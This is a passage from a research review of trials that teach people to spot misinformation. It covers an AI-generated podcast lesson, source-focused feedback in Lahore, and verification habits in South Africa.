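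The same is true of a smaller trial of AI-generated lessons. In *Impact of Using Generative AI based Podcasts for Countering Misinformation*, Ali and Qazi (2025) planned to play 125 people a ten-minute podcast made with Google's NotebookLM and another 125 people unrelated audio. If the method works, it could make spoken lessons cheap to produce in many languages. But a trial this size could reliably detect only effects above about 0.35 standard deviations, so it would probably miss an effect as small as that of feedback in Lahore. LUMS has also evaluated lessons that influential people spread within their own communities, which would draw on existing trust, but its summary includes no results.

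### Did the lessons change a habit?

In the first Lahore trial, the feedback also changed the reasons people gave for their answers. They became less likely to mention their political or religious beliefs (by 0.11 standard deviations) and more likely to mention a problem with the source (by 0.14). If people judge news better after they start paying attention to its source, relying on their existing beliefs was probably one cause of their earlier mistakes.

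The researchers assigned the feedback at random, but not the habit. Participants may have repeated what the fieldworker had taught them but judged the stories in some other way. General suspicion is a less likely explanation for why people who received feedback recognised more false stories than the control group. They called 59% of stories fake, compared with 54% in the control group, but the researchers calculated that choosing that 59% at random would have led them to recognise fewer false stories than the control group.

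Both interventions seem to have worked by changing how people reacted when they saw a claim, rather than by getting them to check more claims. In Lahore, the feedback did not make people more likely to say they would search online for a story. In South Africa, participants learned more about how to verify news but did not report verifying it more often. An approach that doesn't depend on extra checking suits busy people with expensive mobile data.

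Looking at the source should also help against AI-written text, which may not contain the incorrect language that the Lahore video warned about. This is harder in a chat, where the only visible source of a forwarded message may be the relative who sent it. Someone who has learned to trust reliable sources could easily trust a message from a careful aunt, even if she does not know where it came from. A lesson for WhatsApp users would have to teach them to ask the sender where she got the message.
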